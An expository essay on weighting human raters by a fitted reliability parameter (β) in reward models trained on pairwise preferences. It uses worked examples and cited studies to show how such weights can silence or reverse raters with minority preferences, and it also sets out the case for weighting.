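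Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) adapted the idea to paired comparisons in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. In their model, a worker reports the choice that the Bradley–Terry model generates with probability q, and otherwise reports the opposite. If Δ is the gap between the two options,

P(a over b) = q·σ(Δ) + (1 − q)·σ(−Δ).

Other models multiply the score gap Δ by a number β for each worker, which gives σ(βΔ). Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) note in *TRUST, DON'T TRUST, OR FLIP* that these crowd models rank a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model has to score new ones. Current methods replace the list of scores with a neural network and keep β.

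### How much each rater counts

Suppose a rater picks a with probability p = σ(βΔ). Let y be 1 if she picks a and 0 if she picks b. Her label adds

y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood, which the developer maximizes. The derivative with respect to Δ is β(y − p), so a pick for a pushes the estimated gap up if β is positive, and a surprising pick pushes harder. Differentiating again gives −β²p(1 − p), whichever answer she picked. Statisticians call the size of this number, β²p(1 − p), the information in her label. If each rater's labels alone would give a slightly different estimate of Δ, the joint fit is roughly the average of those estimates, weighted by information.

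| Reward gap Δ | Information from a rater with β = 1 | Information from a rater with β = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.786 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.2 |

When the gap is 0.5, a label from the rater with β = 2 gives about 3.3 times as much information about the gap's size as a label from the rater with β = 1. Once the gap exceeds about 1.7, the label from the rater with β = 1 gives more. At a gap of 3, the more consistent rater picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, so her labels show which answer is better but give little information about how much better.

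Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same quantity, β, to decide which rater should label which pair. They prove that the rater with the highest β is not always the most informative, and suggest that a developer with legal questions should not ask only lawyers. That advice applies when the developer wants to measure how much better one answer is than the other. If the developer only needs to know which answer is better, and both raters judge by the same standard, the rater with the higher β is always more useful.

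Fitting a separate reward model to each rater gives a steadier rater a larger reward gap, and estimating β also corrects this distortion. If one rater picks option a 95% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, a shared-reward model can fit both rates with a single gap and a β three times as large for the steadier rater. Her steadiness then makes her labels more precise evidence about the gap without making the gap larger.

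### The best weights when one answer is right

A classical result about voting justifies weights of this kind. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that a group choosing between two answers is right most often if each vote has the weight

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is now the voter's chance of being right. This extends the earlier argument about two raters who disagree. The total weight behind a minus the total weight behind b is the logarithm of the odds that a is right, so the group should choose the heavier side.

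Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 65% of the time. The first rater has a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.62 each, so the first rater's choice wins unless all four others disagree with it. The weighted vote is right 90.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a simple majority vote.

In the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(βΔ), so ln(p / (1 − p)) = βΔ. For pairs with the same gap, the best weight is therefore proportional to β.

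The result needs several assumptions:

- One answer is right for everyone, and the two answers were equally likely to be right beforehand.
- Both kinds of mistake are equally costly.
- The raters' errors are independent. Three raters who all pick the longer answer supply about as much evidence as one.
- Each rater's accuracy is known, and is the same whichever answer is right.

A developer can measure a rater's accuracy with questions whose answers are known. A reliability number (β) fitted only to raters' picks is a substitute for this measurement, and it can be badly wrong when raters want different things.

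### Seven raters against three

Suppose ten raters compare concise answers with detailed ones that are equally accurate. Seven prefer the concise answers and three prefer the detailed ones, and each rater picks the kind they prefer 80% of the time. All ten are equally self-consistent, and each would make the same choice again 68% of the time if shown the same pair.

| Method | Reward lead of a over b | Fitted β for the three |
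|---|---|---|
| Pool all the labels | 0.49 | – |
| Average ten separate fits | 0.55 | – |
| One reward, with no β below 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| One reward, with negative β allowed | 1.39 | −1 |

The last two rows set the seven raters' β to 1. A positive β would mean that the other three pick a more than half the time, but they do so only 20% of the time. If the model doesn't allow a negative β, the closest it can get to 20% is 50%, at a β of 0. Their information is then zero, and the developer gets the same reward as if they had never taken part.

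A negative β reverses the votes of the three minority raters. With β = −1, the model gives each of the three a 20% chance of picking a. When one of them picks b, her vote pushes the gap up by β(y − p) = −1 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.2. When one of the seven picks a, her vote pushes it up by 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. So a minority vote for b counts as much in favour of a as a majority vote for a does.

The difference carries over to the finished system. With training strength set to 1, training on the pooled reward multiplies the odds of a concise answer by 1.6, while training on the reward fitted with a separate β for each rater multiplies them by 4.

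The fitted β measures how much a rater agrees with the crowd, which can differ from how consistent the rater's own choices are. For example, suppose an eleventh rater joins and the reward gap stays at 1.39.

| Eleventh rater | Repeats her choice | β if it can't go below 0 | β if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely leans towards a (picks it 60% of the time) | 52% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Strongly prefers b (picks it 99% of the time) | 98% | 0 | −3.3 |

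The nearly random rater gets some positive weight. The steadiest rater of all gets none, or becomes the strongest evidence against her own preference.

If a rater has a single β for all topics, disagreeing with the crowd on some topics also reduces the weight of her labels on the others. Suppose she agrees with the crowd on three-quarters of topics and disagrees on the rest, and on every topic she picks the option she prefers 80% of the time. If the other raters' labels determine the reward and the reward gap between options is always 1.39, her estimated β is 0.45. Her labels then carry less than a third as much information as a majority rater's, even on the topics where they agree.

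### Letting β vary by topic or background

Liu, Shi and Sun give each rater a separate β for each topic, because a rater may know law but not music. This would stop a disagreement on one topic from lowering a rater's weight on the others, but raters in the minority would still look unreliable on the disputed topic.

They tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. There was too little data to estimate every rater's β on every topic, so they sorted raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. They also set every group's β on one topic to 1, which assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic. Their algorithm then chose which comparisons to use and which group should label them.

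In the evaluation, each learned reward model picked one of the two to four answers that PRISM participants had scored for each question. With comparisons chosen in batches of 50, the answers picked by the full method had an average human score of 69.7, against 68.7 when comparisons and raters were chosen at random. With batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. Choosing only the raters gave averages of 69.3 and 69.1, so it beat random choice only with batches of 50. The full method gave a small, statistically reliable gain, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from choosing raters by β. An average score also can't show whether a small group did worse.

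Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead make β a function of the rater's background, such as age or gender. They interpret a positive β as expertise or rationality, and a β of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. In simulations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time, so the intervals are well calibrated when the method's assumptions hold.

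One of those assumptions determines which raters count as rational. Because choices depend only on β times the reward gap, the developer has to fix part of the formula for β in advance. In the simulation, β was x + x³/2 + x²/3, where x stood for a rater's background and the first term was fixed. β is negative whenever x is negative, so half of the simulated raters tended to pick the worse answer. Reversing the signs of the reward and every β would have explained the choices equally well, and only the fixed term ruled that out. With real raters, the developer would be deciding which backgrounds to trust before seeing any labels.

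Background also affects the weight of raters who have not yet made any choices. If the three raters who like detail are all over 60, the model will estimate a low β for people over 60. A new rater aged 65 would then start with little influence, however carefully she worked and whichever answers she preferred.

### Reversing a rater's votes

Hosseini and colleagues call β trust and deliberately allow it to be negative. They train simulated robots on comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. If a rater consistently prefers the worse behaviour, her choices are as informative as a good rater's once the system reverses them.

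The raters' choices alone don't determine which raters to reverse, because flipping the sign of both the reward and everyone's trust leaves every choice probability unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in all raters and a reward of zero for everything, so the first step of training is close to an equal vote. The larger group of raters sets the direction of the reward, and trust in the others then falls.

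They tested this with simulated raters who were reliable, random or opposed to the true reward. The system found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one opponent, but never with one reliable rater and three opponents, where it reversed the reliable rater's choices instead of the opponents'. In a larger test with ten raters in every possible mix, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered opponents, and failed when opponents outnumbered reliable raters.

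So the method can fail even under the estimation aim if most raters share a misconception. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives a realistic example in which people outside a targeted group may miss coded language that members of the group recognise as abusive. The paper raises this as a problem for ordinary agreement statistics, but a system that reversed dissenters' ratings would do more harm, because it would count each correct warning as evidence that the message was harmless.

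If the aim is welfare, reversing a rater's choices has no justification, because it would count someone who likes detailed answers as preferring concise ones. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method suits only raters who share an underlying objective, and that it could override valid minority preferences.

### Lowering β where a judge suspects bias

Horter and colleagues lower β for labels that an AI judge flags as possibly biased. Disagreeing with the majority does not by itself reduce a rater's weight, so the method can follow a careful minority when most raters make the same mistake.

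They tested this on questions designed to elicit biases such as anchoring, where an early piece of information has too much influence. Each question had an unbiased answer that they treated as correct. When three-quarters of the simulated labels favoured the biased answer, a language model trained with the adjusted β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for one trained with a fixed β and 42.4% for the same model before this training. When the labels were evenly split, the model trained with the adjusted β was correct 82.7% of the time and the one trained with a fixed β 47.9%.

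The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge when it tended to get the direction wrong.

These questions have better and worse answers, so they suit the estimation aim. On a matter of taste, a judge that treated the wish for a long answer as a bias would remove the three raters' influence, just as a β of 0 does. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret people's choices only where psychologists have shown that people reason poorly.

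### Keeping raters separate

Researchers who study subjective labels, such as whether a comment is offensive, have tried to avoid treating a single label as correct. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani and colleagues (2022) trained one network with a separate output for each annotator. The network learns about language from everyone's labels, and each output predicts one annotator's judgment. A developer can combine the predictions afterwards.

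*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) makes that last step explicit. A developer specifies which people or groups sit on a jury, and in what proportions. The system predicts how each juror would judge a comment and combines their verdicts. The juries that practitioners composed for judging online comments changed 14% of the outcomes. In the example of the ten raters, a developer could give seven seats to people who like concision and three to people who like detail, or give each side five. The developer sets each side's influence directly, without using a fitted β.

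*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) lets the reward depend on the rater's characteristics. When comparing answers to "What is a star?", a scientist may prefer one about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old may prefer one about a glowing ball in the sky. A model with a single reward and a separate β for each rater would have to treat one of them as less rational. A model with a separate reward for each kind of person can treat both as consistent.

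Such a model has many more numbers to estimate. With 10 facts about each rater and 4,096 features of each answer, there are 40,960 combinations. Lee and colleagues assume that a few underlying patterns explain most of them. With two patterns, the model needs about 8,200 numbers.

Their model also assumes that everyone is equally noisy, so if one group works carelessly, its members seem to have weaker tastes. And characteristics explain only some disagreements. *Are we chasing ghosts?* reports that part of the polarization among annotators can't be attributed to any grouping of them, known or unknown.

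A developer can instead group raters by how they answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree, and compares this with modelling each annotator individually and with taking the majority's label. Clustering the ten raters would put the seven in one group and the three in another. Each rater's β, fitted within their group, would then be 1. A rater who guessed would agree with neither group and get a β near 0 in both.

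### Minority views are harder to predict

A system that models raters separately may still represent some better than others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings, including versions of Davani's approach, on 46 English-language datasets. Annotators who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by about 2.5% of the scale's squared range. On a scale from 0 to 100, that could raise a typical error from 25 points to about 30.

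The number of labels a person had given made no detectable difference. Collecting more labels from people with unusual views may therefore not close the gap, although the study is correlational and didn't test this directly. A jury with several dissenting members would rely on the predictions most likely to be wrong.

Some of the effect probably comes from carelessness. Someone who labels at random disagrees with others, and no algorithm can predict their labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not measure self-consistency, so they can't separate careless annotators from careful ones with unpopular opinions. Repeating some items would help distinguish the two groups.

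Combining labels can hide disagreements between groups of raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes the safety judgments of demographic groups as sets of rules. For most groups, it found rules that identified content the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that standard agreement statistics make this problem worse because a developer can raise the scores by removing annotators who disagree.

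These studies concern majority votes, agreement statistics and individual predictions. None of them compares reward models trained on the same real raters with and without a β for each rater, which would show whose preferences disappear. The arithmetic for the ten raters suggests that more could be lost with individual βs than with pooling, which at least reduces the majority's lead from 1.39 to 0.49.

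Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the loss. If the same ten raters supplied the test labels, any reward that scored a higher would match 62% of their picks, whether the margin was 0.49 or 1.39.

### The case for weighting

Defenders of reliability weights can reply that equal weighting is also unfair to some raters. Suppose the three other raters had no preference for detail and guessed. Pooling would then shrink the lead of a from 1.39 to 0.90, although every rater who was paying attention agreed about it. If the three always picked the longer answer without reading, the lead would fall to 0.24. Fitting a β for each rater restores it to 1.39 in both cases.

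In one of Hosseini and colleagues' robot experiments, a simulated arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four simulated raters always favoured the worse behaviour. A standard method that weighted all raters equally almost never learned the task, while the version with signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time. When the fourth rater guessed instead, all the methods learned the task and the differences were smaller. The strongest evidence for weighting raters unequally therefore comes from cases where a rater is systematically wrong, and these experiments don't show how common such raters are among people who rate chatbots.

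Reliability weights are also easier to defend when the task has a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system in which annotators vote on whether a product has been put in the right category. An annotator's weight changes with how often she agrees with the weighted consensus, and a person reviews tied votes. But the weights are crude. If an annotator agrees with the consensus more than half the time, her weight drifts towards the maximum, so a good annotator and a mediocre one can end up with the same weight.

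A β of 0 can describe both a rater who guesses and one who steadily disagrees. A rater's own picks can often show which she is doing. Someone who favours b 80% of the time has about an 80% chance of picking a on at most four of 16 similar pairs, compared with 4% for someone who guesses. Telling them apart by how often they repeat a choice (68% of the time for the rater who favours b, 50% for the guesser) would take about 45 repeated pairs.

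A negative β is therefore a useful warning, even if the developer never reverses anyone's votes. The next step is to check which comparisons the rater and the crowd disagree on. A rater who has confused the two buttons will also choose answers with obvious factual errors. A rater who likes detail will reject those answers and disagree with the crowd only when choosing between concise and detailed answers.
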